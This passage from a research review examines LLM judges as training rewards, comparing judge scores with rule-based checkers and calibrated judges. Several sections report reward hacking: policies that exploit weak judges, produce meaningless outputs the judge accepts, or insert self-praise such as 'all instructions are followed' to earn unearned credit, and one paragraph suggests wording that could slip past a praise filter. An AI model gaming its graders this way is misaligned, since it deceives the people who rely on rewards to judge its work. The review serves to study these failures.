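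This explanation is less convincing because Qwen3 8B also ruined the 4B and 1.7B policies, for which it was not a self-judge. All three models belong to the same family, but so does Qwen3 235B, which trained an 8B policy to 0.42 on the mixed prompts. The audit didn't detect what ruined the policies, since the two judges make similar mistakes on fixed answers. Their reported figures imply a $J$ of about 0.57 for Qwen3 8B and 0.60 for Qwen3 235B, and both accept roughly a third of unmet criteria.

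Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause. The logs show that training went poorly or collapsed, and that answers lengthened slowly or hardly at all. This doesn't look like the usual padding, but the policy could have exploited the judge in some other way. A technical fault is also possible, since Qwen3 8B failed to give a usable verdict on 8.2% of criteria in the screening, while most of the other chosen judges never failed.

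Other evidence on self-judging is mixed. In Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, policies that judged their own maths answers increasingly approved them, although most were wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with itself as the judge and report no collapse, but they give only each run's best score, which would hide a later decline. None of these studies isolated the effect of self-judging, which would require training several policies with several judges of similar accuracy, so that each judge grades itself in one run and other models in the rest.

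### Ranking answers to the same prompt

Agreement may predict training so poorly because most agreement figures pool verdicts from many prompts, while GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. A judge can do well on the pooled figure by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, but this ability is useless for GRPO.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, as GRPO does with rewards, lowered the correlation to 0.27.

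The two figures are connected by a formula. Let $B_s$ and $B_q$ be the shares of variance in the judge's scores and the reference scores that come from differences between prompts, and let $W_s$ and $W_q$ be the shares from differences between answers to the same prompt. Then

$$r=\sqrt{B_s B_q}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{W_s W_q}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The second term is therefore about 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06. A judge that could not rank answers to the same prompt would still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41.

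The judge's top-scoring answer was the best of the four for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice. Choosing it captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Ties were a major reason for the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and 67% of pairs were tied.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring them, recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the scores tied but the reference preferred one answer, the direct comparison agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. The gains were less reliable in stricter tests with four answers.

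Landesberg did not train any policies and presents the consequences for training only as an implication. They could be worse than these figures suggest, because some of the four answers came from different models or instructions, and answers sampled from a single policy are probably more alike and harder to rank. A rubric may help, though. When Zhang and colleagues gave judges a rubric and had them pick one answer from several by the same model, the chosen answer scored on average 7.8 points higher than a single attempt when there were four candidates, and 17.2 points higher when there were forty. But the final grader used the same rubrics, so the gain may be smaller by other standards.

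### Ties and the form of the verdict

Zhang and colleagues also compared training with a judge that marks each criterion true or false to training with a judge that scores each criterion from 0 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B on medical and science questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge, and graded the results with gpt-oss-120b.

Their example of eight answers, in which 15 of the 28 pairs tie, shows how ties affect training. Under GRPO, the six answers with a reward of 0.8 each have an advantage of +0.47, and those with 0.6 and 0 have −0.28 and −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer, but GRPO reinforces the six tied answers equally, even if one is excellent and another barely acceptable.

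A finer scale makes ties less likely. With seven equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow eight different rewards, while scores from 0 to 10 allow 71. The finer scale reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. It also produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, it did so in seven of eight, by an average of about one point out of 100, but with the smaller judge it did so in only three of eight.

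These better policies were trained on less accurate verdicts, as gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell in all four settings when it used the finer scale. This can happen when, for example, a criterion asks for both the usual dose and the maximum daily dose. An answer that gives both deserves a 10, and an answer that gives only one deserves a 5. A judge that scores them 9 and 6 is wrong both times but ranks them correctly. A lenient true-or-false judge marks the criterion as met for both answers, which is right for the first but gives the policy no extra reward for including both doses.

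The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, either. For true-or-false verdicts, Zhang and colleagues counted matches with the majority of three stronger models. For scores, they measured the distance from those models' average, so a score one point off counted as 90% correct. They gave scores the same partial credit when measuring repeatability and robustness to stricter or more lenient instructions. The finer scale did better on both in seven of eight settings, but some of that advantage may come from the partial credit.

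### Why ties are not the whole explanation

If ties were the main obstacle, other changes that add ties should also make policies worse. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on how to ask for a true-or-false verdict don't fit this prediction well. The table shows the science results for Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. The last two columns are scores on two sets of science questions.

| What the judge does | Tied pairs | Groups with no signal | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
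|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, then gives a verdict | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558 | 0.516 |
| Gives a verdict, then explains | 33.6% | 5.9% | 0.572 | 0.528 |
| Gives only a verdict | 38.5% | 10.3% | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Judges all criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547 | 0.494 |

Both policies did better in both subjects when this judge gave its verdict before explaining it, even though that order produced more ties. They scored only one or two points lower when the judge assessed all the criteria in one call, although a third of the groups then provided no signal. In a medical run with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, asking for the verdict alone raised the share of such groups from 6.2% to 38.8%, and the policy scored just as well. It is plausible that finer scores help by breaking ties, but no experiment tested this by changing only the number of ties.

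Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it, which giving the verdict first would prevent. This can't fully explain the results. With the smaller judge, asking for a verdict and then an explanation did at least as well in every comparison as asking for the verdict alone. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence it, and any advantage must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. These short explanations from a 3-billion-parameter model are very different from the long, distilled reasoning that Liu and colleagues studied, so the two results don't conflict.

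*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why the format of a verdict matters so much. It describes a model that scored the similarity of two matching sentences as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced which internal connections produced verdicts in five open models. The two formats shared a set of components in the middle and later layers, but used different components near the output to turn the judgement into a number or a word. A judge may therefore compute much the same judgement in either format, but lose different parts of it in the conversion to an answer. The researchers did not test whether this affects training.

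### Cheap judges and exploited judges

The results of Plesner and colleagues seem to contradict those of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose policy increasingly exploited a weak judge. The two studies are similar in many ways, so they are useful to compare.

| | Plesner and colleagues | Mahmoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap or weak judges | gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 26B and others | GPT-4o-mini |
| Agreement with the reference in medicine | 84% and 78% | 82.9% |
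| Policies | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B |
| Training steps | About 100 in medicine, 50 in law and finance | 450 |
| Reference | Average of three frontier models | Panel of three frontier models |
| Search for false credit during training | No | Yes |
| Comparison without the rubric | No | Yes |

The difference can't come from the reference judges, because both studies used recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agreement figures don't show that newer cheap judges are more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, although the figures come from different answers and rubrics and aren't strictly comparable. The newer judges' errors might still be harder to exploit, but agreement on fixed answers can't show that. Liu and colleagues' 14B and 4B judges had similar agreement, but training with them led to opposite results.

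Run length is a better explanation. On HealthBench, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy improved under the weak judge until about step 200, then began to get worse. If they had stopped at step 100, they too would have seen a policy that was still improving. Step counts aren't exactly comparable between the studies, because batch sizes and learning rates can differ, but most of the late problems in longer experiments, such as the planted self-praise habits, appeared well after step 100.

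Much of the contradiction also comes from measuring different things. Plesner and colleagues measured how good the final policy was, while Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the new credit was false. A policy can earn a lot of false credit and still improve. On HealthBench, the best checkpoint trained with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge was only 2.6 points behind the best one trained with their strong judge. Plesner and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between their cheapest acceptable judge and the best one.

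The reference judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* graded with the same kind of rubric used for the reward. They could detect when a training judge marked a criterion wrongly, but not when meeting every criterion made an answer worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers without the rubric and found that problem even with their strong judge.

Only some of these explanations have direct support. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge while keeping the policy and prompts the same, and the exploitation rate was much lower with the stronger judge, although they ran each combination only once. Their runs also show that a decline can begin after a hundred steps of real improvement, and that the verdict on the same policy can reverse when the panel doesn't see the rubric. Plesner and colleagues did not continue their runs, test for reward hacking or compare answers without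 the rubric, so it is conjecture that their cheap judges would fail in the same way. Gemma 4 26B might hold up much better than GPT-4o-mini over 450 steps.

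## Judge rewards compared with verifiable rewards

Studies of judge rewards often use runs that are too short to reveal many problems, which appear only after several hundred steps. Researchers using verifiable rewards have trained for thousands of steps and can partly predict how a long run will end.

### A curve that levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) on measuring how results improve with compute. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a program checking the final answers. Every 100 steps, they had the policy attempt 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each and recorded the share of attempts that passed. They fitted this curve:

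$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For example, suppose a policy starts at 0.25, has a ceiling of 0.65 and reaches the halfway point, 0.45, after 4,000 GPU-hours. With $B=1$, it reaches 0.57 after 16,000 hours and 0.63 after 64,000. With $B=2$, it reaches 0.63 after 16,000 hours, but the ceiling is still 0.65.

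To test whether the curve could predict later results, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000 hours, or 7,400 steps. The later results followed the curve closely, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65, compared with a fitted ceiling of 0.645. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the fitted ceiling. A power law fitted to the same data, the usual choice for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 1.0.

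Some design choices raised the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the policy approached it. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, while changing how advantages were normalised made little difference. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early training but raised the ceiling. The worse options would therefore have looked better in a short test, which is a reason to be cautious about choosing a judge from 50 or 100 steps of training.

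A larger policy, Llama 4 Scout, also had a much higher performance ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the compute. The evidence on larger policies is more mixed with judge rewards.

The method works only for stable runs, and the study's own baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Its curve can only rise towards a ceiling, so it cannot represent the late decline seen in many runs with judge rewards.

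### What the curve would measure with a judge

Khatri and colleagues leave rewards from language models to future work, but the earlier formula for the average reward from a right-or-wrong judge, $\text{FP}+Ja$, gives some idea of what their curve would mean. Suppose the true accuracy $a$ follows the saturating curve, starting at $a_0$. The judge's average reward then follows

$$R_C=\text{FP}+J\,a_0+\frac{J\,(A-a_0)}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

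as long as the two error rates stay constant. The halfway point and the steepness are unchanged, so the reward would still show how quickly the policy learns. The start and the ceiling would both be wrong. With the language-model verifier from the earlier MATH-500 example, a policy that improves from 0.25 to 0.65 would appear to improve from 0.46 to 0.66. The ceiling looks right by coincidence, but half of the improvement has disappeared.

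If the policy learns to exploit the judge, the curve is much less informative about the quality of the answers. In Wang's experiment, the weakest Qwen judge accepted 100% of the policy's answers by step 150, when only 9% were correct. A saturating curve might fit that reward very well and give a ceiling of 1.0, but a successful extrapolation would show only that the judge's scores are predictable. To learn about quality, researchers would have to fit a curve to a separate measurement, such as accuracy on problems with known answers, and allow for a peak followed by a fall.

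The checker's errors also affect the measured ceiling for a verifiable reward. If a program rejects 8% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a measured ceiling of 0.645 corresponds to a true ceiling of about 0.70.

### Which mistakes each kind of checker makes

Rad and colleagues found that checkers with the same $J$ did more harm when they tended to accept wrong answers than when they tended to reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi compare the error rates across their 58 studies.

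Programs that compare a final answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On maths, they almost never accept a wrong answer, but they accept only 86 to 93% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they accept 35 to 58% of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The program's settings also matter. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers, and nearly all of one configuration's failures came from spaces and punctuation.

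Unit tests mostly err in the opposite direction, because a wrong program can pass if no test covers its fault. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, by a factor of 80, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19 to 29%. Tests written by a language model can also reject correct programs. In one study of software repairs, 61.9% of such tests rejected the known correct fix.

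Even a proof checker can reward the wrong thing. It guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem. An audit of five formal-proof benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements and statements that nobody could prove.

Language-model judges tend to err towards accepting answers, but there are exceptions. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs towards accepting or rejecting depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

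### Rules and judges on the same maths problems

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported the survey's recall figures for maths and science in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, and also trained policies with both kinds of checker. They first collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets and had GPT-4o label each one by comparing it with the known answer. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels (a kappa of 0.93). When the three rule-based checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but their recall fell as low as 78% on the hardest dataset.

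For training, they combined a rule-based checker with a judge. The rules grade every answer first, and the judge sees only the answers that the rules reject, along with the known answer. This arrangement can recover right answers in an unfamiliar notation, but it also gives wrong answers a second chance. If the rules never accept a wrong answer, the change in $J$ is

$$J_{\text{hybrid}}-J_{\text{rules}}=\text{FN}_{\text{rules}}\cdot s-\text{FP}_{\text{judge}}$$

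where $s$ is the share of wrongly rejected answers that the judge recovers. If the rules reject 8% of right answers and the judge recovers half of them, the gain is 4 points. The judge must therefore accept fewer than 4% of wrong answers, or the combination is worse than the rules alone.

Combining the rules with an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge improved results, but training took 25.7% longer. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO, averaged 57.3% over six maths benchmarks at its best checkpoint, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone and 41.0% before training. The advantage over the rules alone grew to 3.6 points on general science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of right answers.

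More training did not close the gap on maths, so the rules' errors seem to have limited final performance and not just slowed learning. This can happen even without a KL penalty if the rules always mark the right answers to some problems as wrong.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on labelled answers, which raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on answers that the rules had rejected. Yet the best policy trained with it scored only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped, but GPT-4o's score for the same policy did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had switched to meaningless outputs that the judge accepted, as in several other studies that Gupta and Joshi cite.

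Accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed too, so the fall was not just a matter of GPT-4o's opinion.

The untuned judge also made many of the same mistakes in a separate test with wrong answers designed to fool a verifier, but the policy trained against it never exploited them. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find them. If so, the same judge could fail with a stronger policy or in a longer run.

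One fine-tuned judge, the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, did hold up. It outputs a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy trained with it did about as well as, or better than, those trained with the other checkers. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a wrong answer more ways to influence the verdict. Size probably doesn't explain the result, because a 0.5-billion-parameter version of xVerify was equally hard to fool in the separate test. But xVerify also had different training data, so it is unclear how much omitting the reasoning helped.

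This seems to contradict the earlier finding that judges do better when they reason at length, but the tasks are very different. Comparing a final answer with a known one needs little reasoning, and a judge of open-ended answers has no known answer to compare with.

### Answers that a program can't easily check

Judge rewards compare more favorably with verifiable rewards when the answers are complicated. *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, by a team from Meta and two universities, looks at problems whose answers are equations, matrices or piecewise functions. A program can fail to match two equivalent answers just because one writes the product over $n$ and the other over $m$.

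The team collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify, a widely used checking program, disagreed with OpenAI's o3, and people agreed with one another on which was right. They sided with o3 in 94% of the cases. Math-Verify's reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70. Answer checkers therefore sometimes accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones, but these counts don't show how common each error is, because the team deliberately sampled equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement.

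The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three checkers on two sets of problems. The table gives average scores across benchmarks with several types of answers.

| Source of the reward | Trained on easy-to-check answers | Trained on hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Math-Verify (a program) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (1.5B judge) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (large judge) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

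On easy-to-check answers, the choice of checker hardly mattered. On hard-to-check ones, training with the program improved the policy slightly, training with the large judge improved it a lot, and training with the small judge made it worse than before. The large judge's advantage also appears on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems with numerical answers, so it is not only the result of one model's bias toward another's answers. The policy scored 12.5% on AIME before training, and afterward scored 22.7% with the large judge, 5.5% with the program and 0.4% with the small judge.

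Random errors don't easily explain the small judge's failure. It agreed with people on 83% of the disputed cases, and its precision and recall there imply a $J$ between 0.7 and 0.8, which should lead to steady improvement. The policy probably learned to exploit the judge's errors, as happened with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't describe the policy's answers.

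Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The results with these two judges roughly fit this pattern. But it doesn't give a general threshold, since Plesner and colleagues trained good policies with rubric judges whose agreement was below 80%.

### A judge trained for the task

In a second set of experiments, the Meta team trained the judge itself. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each problem, and gpt-oss-120b labelled them right or wrong. The team used reinforcement learning to train the judge, Qwen3-32B, to reason about an answer and give the same verdict as the label. They then trained the policy with this judge on 3,000 problems. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems with numerical answers. Before training, the policy's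 average accuracy was 35.2%.

| Source of the reward | Hard to check, known answer given | Hard to check, no known answer | Easy to check, known answer given | Easy to check, no known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 35.7 | – | 39.6 | – |
| general-verifier | 37.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained judge | 40.7 | 38.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained judge | 41.2 | 41.9 | – | – |
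| Qwen3-32B, trained judge | 43.2 | 43.4 | 40.9 | 41.2 |

The comparison on hard-to-check problems is biased against the program because the team chose problems whose answers a rule-based program could not check. The more informative result is that the trained judge, without access to the known answers, did better on these problems (43.4%) than Math-Verify did on problems suited to it (39.6%). A developer may therefore gain more from hard problems with a good judge than from easy problems with a reliable program.

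Giving the judge the known answer made it about 10 points more accurate but did not improve the policy.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

Huang and colleagues conclude that judges make training fragile, while the Meta team concludes that they improve it. Most of the difference comes from how well the checking program already worked without a judge. In Huang and colleagues' maths problems, the program already marked most right answers as correct, so a judge could add a few points at most, and even a small rate of false positives could cancel that gain. On the Meta team's hard-to-check problems, the program gave almost no useful reward, so a judge could make many mistakes and still do better than the program.

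The judges also differed greatly in size. The one that failed in Huang and colleagues' study had 1.5 billion parameters and graded a policy with 7 billion. The Meta team got its best results from a judge with 32 billion parameters that graded a policy with 1.7 billion. When the team used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on hard-to-check answers, that judge failed too. But the same judge helped slightly in their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, so a small judge doesn't always lead to collapse.

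Both studies found that an untuned judge can improve on rules alone, but neither shows that a strong judge remains safe indefinitely. The Meta team trained for at most 1,000 steps, and a policy with 1.7 billion parameters may be too weak to find the faults of a judge almost 20 times its size.

### The gap in ability and the judge's training data

The Meta team directly tested whether a policy needs a judge more capable than itself. They used the same method to train a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge, each on its own answers. The smaller judge's accuracy hardly improved, and the policy trained with it scored 37.8%, slightly below the 38.8% achieved with the untrained version. The larger judge gained about 10 points of accuracy, and the policy trained with it scored 43.4%, up from 41.9% with the untrained version.

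They interpret this as evidence that a gap between judge and policy is essential. But the policy stayed the same, so the result could equally mean that the judge's ability matters and the gap doesn't. Wang's experiment varied both the judge and the policy, and it suggested that ability matters. Qwen3-1.7B also improved by 3.6 points with itself as an untrained judge, so some gain is possible without any gap.

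The source of the answers used to train the judge made a difference too. The team trained three versions of the 32-billion-parameter judge, each on answers from a different model:

| Answers used to train the judge | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weaker than the policy | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, stronger than the policy | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy itself | 43.4 |

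All three judges became more accurate on new answers from the model whose answers they had trained on, but only the judge trained on the policy's own answers produced a better policy than the untrained judge did. The differences are small and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the other two may have done worse by chance. A judge trained on the policy's early answers could also become outdated as the policy changes, and the team did not retrain it during the run.

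The team compared scoring answers singly, in pairs and in threes, using open-ended requests. Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers, eight per prompt. The last three columns are win rates on public benchmarks in which a GPT model compares answers.

| How the judge scored answers | Sets of answers judged per prompt | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
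|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 6.4 | 6.9 | 37.5 |
| Singly | 8 | 5.3 | 12.4 | 40.1 |
| Against one randomly chosen answer | 7 | 6.3 | 13.9 | 41.0 |
| In all pairs | 28 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 43.9 |
| In all threes | 56 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 42.0 |

On hard prompts, only the methods that used more compute improved on the untrained model. Comparing answers in threes had an advantage over comparing them in pairs on these prompts, but it is uncertain because the margin of error is up to one point either way. On the other prompts, comparing in threes did slightly worse. The benchmarks also compare answers, so they may score policies trained on comparisons higher.

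### How error rates shift as the policy improves

A checker's error rates depend on the answers it sees, so they can change during training even if the checker does not. Suppose a policy gets 40 of 100 answers right, and a judge accepts 20 of the 60 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. Training removes the wrong answers that the judge rejects faster than those it accepts. If the policy later gets 80 right, and the judge accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers, the false-positive rate is 75%. If the judge rejects 10% of right answers throughout, $J$ falls from 0.57 to 0.15, even though the policy is twice as accurate and the judge accepts fewer wrong answers.

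Stronger policies' mistakes are also more convincing. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without access to the known answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The judge also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. When a policy begins to solve hard problems, the judge may therefore often reject its correct answers.

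These figures come from comparing different models, and Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that judges that see the known answer drift in the same way. Measurements taken during training runs are rarer. Kenton and colleagues found that their judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the right answers over a run.

The error rates of rule-based checkers also change as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that these checkers recognised a smaller share of right answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems with more complicated answers. During training, however, a policy can learn to use the notation that the checker accepts, which lowers the false-negative rate. By contrast, when a policy learns what a language-model judge accepts, false positives become more common.

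A checking program's false positives grow more during training if the policy can learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty coding tests studied in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did not wrongly accept more solutions over 800 steps, probably because each fault was specific to one task. In a set of logic puzzles, by contrast, the program checked only whether the policy's predictions were right, not whether it had found the general rule. The policy learned to list predictions case by case, and by step 500 the reward exceeded the true score by 3.5 points out of 10. The program worked as specified but tested the wrong thing, much like a judge that correctly applies an incomplete rubric.

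### A judge that reports how sure it is

If a judge's scores were accurate probabilities, they might come closer to a verifiable reward. A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) test whether a calibrated judge without the answer key can train a policy as well as the answer key does.

Their judge is a model with about 26 billion parameters, built by their own company, FuturixAI, on a Qwen model. It reads a problem and an answer and outputs a probability for each of two options, "correct" and "incorrect", without writing any text. To cancel any preference for the first option, they ask the question in both orders and average the results. They then adjust the average $p$ with two fitted numbers:

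$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They fitted $a=1.036$ and $b=-0.556$ on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept them fixed during training. With these values, a raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 100 steps with each of four rewards and kept everything else the same. The rewards came from the calibrated judge, the Qwen model on which the judge is based, the answer key and a coin flip. The Qwen model's reward was read from the probabilities of its next word and adjusted in the same way.

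| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Coin flip | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The coin-flip run tests whether the judge's verdicts caused the gain, since Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards. Here they barely did, so the verdicts caused most of the gain. The difference between the calibrated judge and the answer key is too small to distinguish from chance (95% interval: −1.75 to +1.5 points). The calibrated judge's lead over the ordinary judge could also be chance ($p=0.16$).

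It is unclear how much of this success comes from calibration. GRPO depends mostly on how the judge ranks answers to the same prompt, and the adjustment above never changes that ranking. The calibrated judge did rank answers better. In groups of eight with only one right answer, it put that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. The researchers did not train a policy with the unadjusted version of the same judge, which would have isolated the effect of calibration.

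The judge stayed calibrated when it moved from grading other models' answers to grading the policy's own. Over 25,600 answers from training, its probabilities differed from the true share of correct answers by 0.074 on average, about half the error of the ordinary judge. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of reward hacking. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge looked sound for more than 400.

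On harder problems, the judge fell behind. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected 1,758 training problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. To provide a signal even when all eight answers to a problem are wrong, they had the judge also estimate which step of an answer contained the first error, and added partial credit:

$$r_{\text{step}}=r+(1-r)\cdot 0.5\cdot g$$

where $g$ is the expected share of the steps that come before the first error. An answer with $r=0.2$ that goes wrong about 60% of the way through earns 0.44.

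After 50 steps, the policy trained with this reward reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key. Using the answer key for right answers and the judge's partial credit for wrong ones gave 75.7%. None of these differences is statistically reliable, but the judge's scores show that it was weak on these problems. It gave the policy's answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, when only 17% were. With partial credit included, right answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap about a third as large as with the answer key.

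The partial credit seems to reflect real errors. When the policy restarted 800 failed answers from just before the step the judge had blamed, it solved the problem 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted from just after that step. For randomly chosen steps, the two rates were almost equal.

The study covers only maths, with one small policy and one random seed, and the judge is about 15 times as large as the policy. MATH is public, so the judge's base model may have seen some of the answers during training. In tests without policy training, the judge's calibration carried over fairly well to other subjects but poorly to code. Only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 were correct, probably because a judge that reads code without running it can miss the case that makes a test fail. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled programs reduced the average calibration error on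 code from 0.142 to 0.090.

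## Developers' training runs and human ratings

Researchers designed most of the experiments described so far to study judge rewards. Developers training a model for use have no planted error to look for and no trusted reward to compare with. Their reports show which faults turn up on real tasks, sometimes with much larger policies, but they are weaker evidence about causes because developers usually change several things at once. Runs that went badly may also never be published.

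### Policies that praise their own answers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on about 5,000 prompts. They built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics for the training. In the first stages, which covered only a few skills, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The team examined answers with unusually high rewards, then added a check that gave a score of zero to any answer containing praise for the user's question or for the answer itself.

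They report that this check stopped sudden jumps in the reward and let them train for longer, but they don't give step counts or reward curves. They call it a deterministic filter, although the version they print appears to be a prompt for a language model, so it can presumably make mistakes too. It also looks for fairly specific wording, such as "this response is" followed by a compliment, so a policy that wrote "every point you raised is covered below" might well get past it.

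Meta ran into the same habit. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick, which has roughly 400 billion parameters, to follow complicated instructions. An answer earned a reward of 1 only if the judge marked every criterion as met:

$$r(x,y)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} c_j(x,y)$$

In early experiments, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge gave it rewards it hadn't earned.

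This is a little surprising, because a flawed answer should rarely earn an all-or-nothing reward. Suppose a rubric has seven criteria and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect answer gets the reward 70% of the time, and an answer that misses one criterion gets it less than 4% of the time. Most of the errors are false negatives, which tend to do less harm than false positives. But if an answer claims to have followed all the instructions, that claim can sway every verdict at once, so the errors are no longer independent.

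He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring the answer to be free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations and the other requiring it to be complete. The reward is the product of the criterion scores, so failing either one reduces it to zero, much like Ant Group's zero score. They also fine-tuned the judge on verdicts from human experts, which raised its agreement with people (F1) from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.

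The evidence that these changes worked consists of sample answers. When asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, a policy trained without the extra criteria explained after each joke which requirements the joke met, then printed revised versions of the whole set. With the criteria, the policy wrote five jokes and stopped. In another example, the policy trained with the untuned judge wrote a party invitation, counted its exclamation marks and rewrote it repeatedly. The policy trained with the tuned judge wrote the invitation once, but it used ten exclamation marks when the user had allowed five, and it capitalized "dragon" in the one paragraph where the user had asked it not to.

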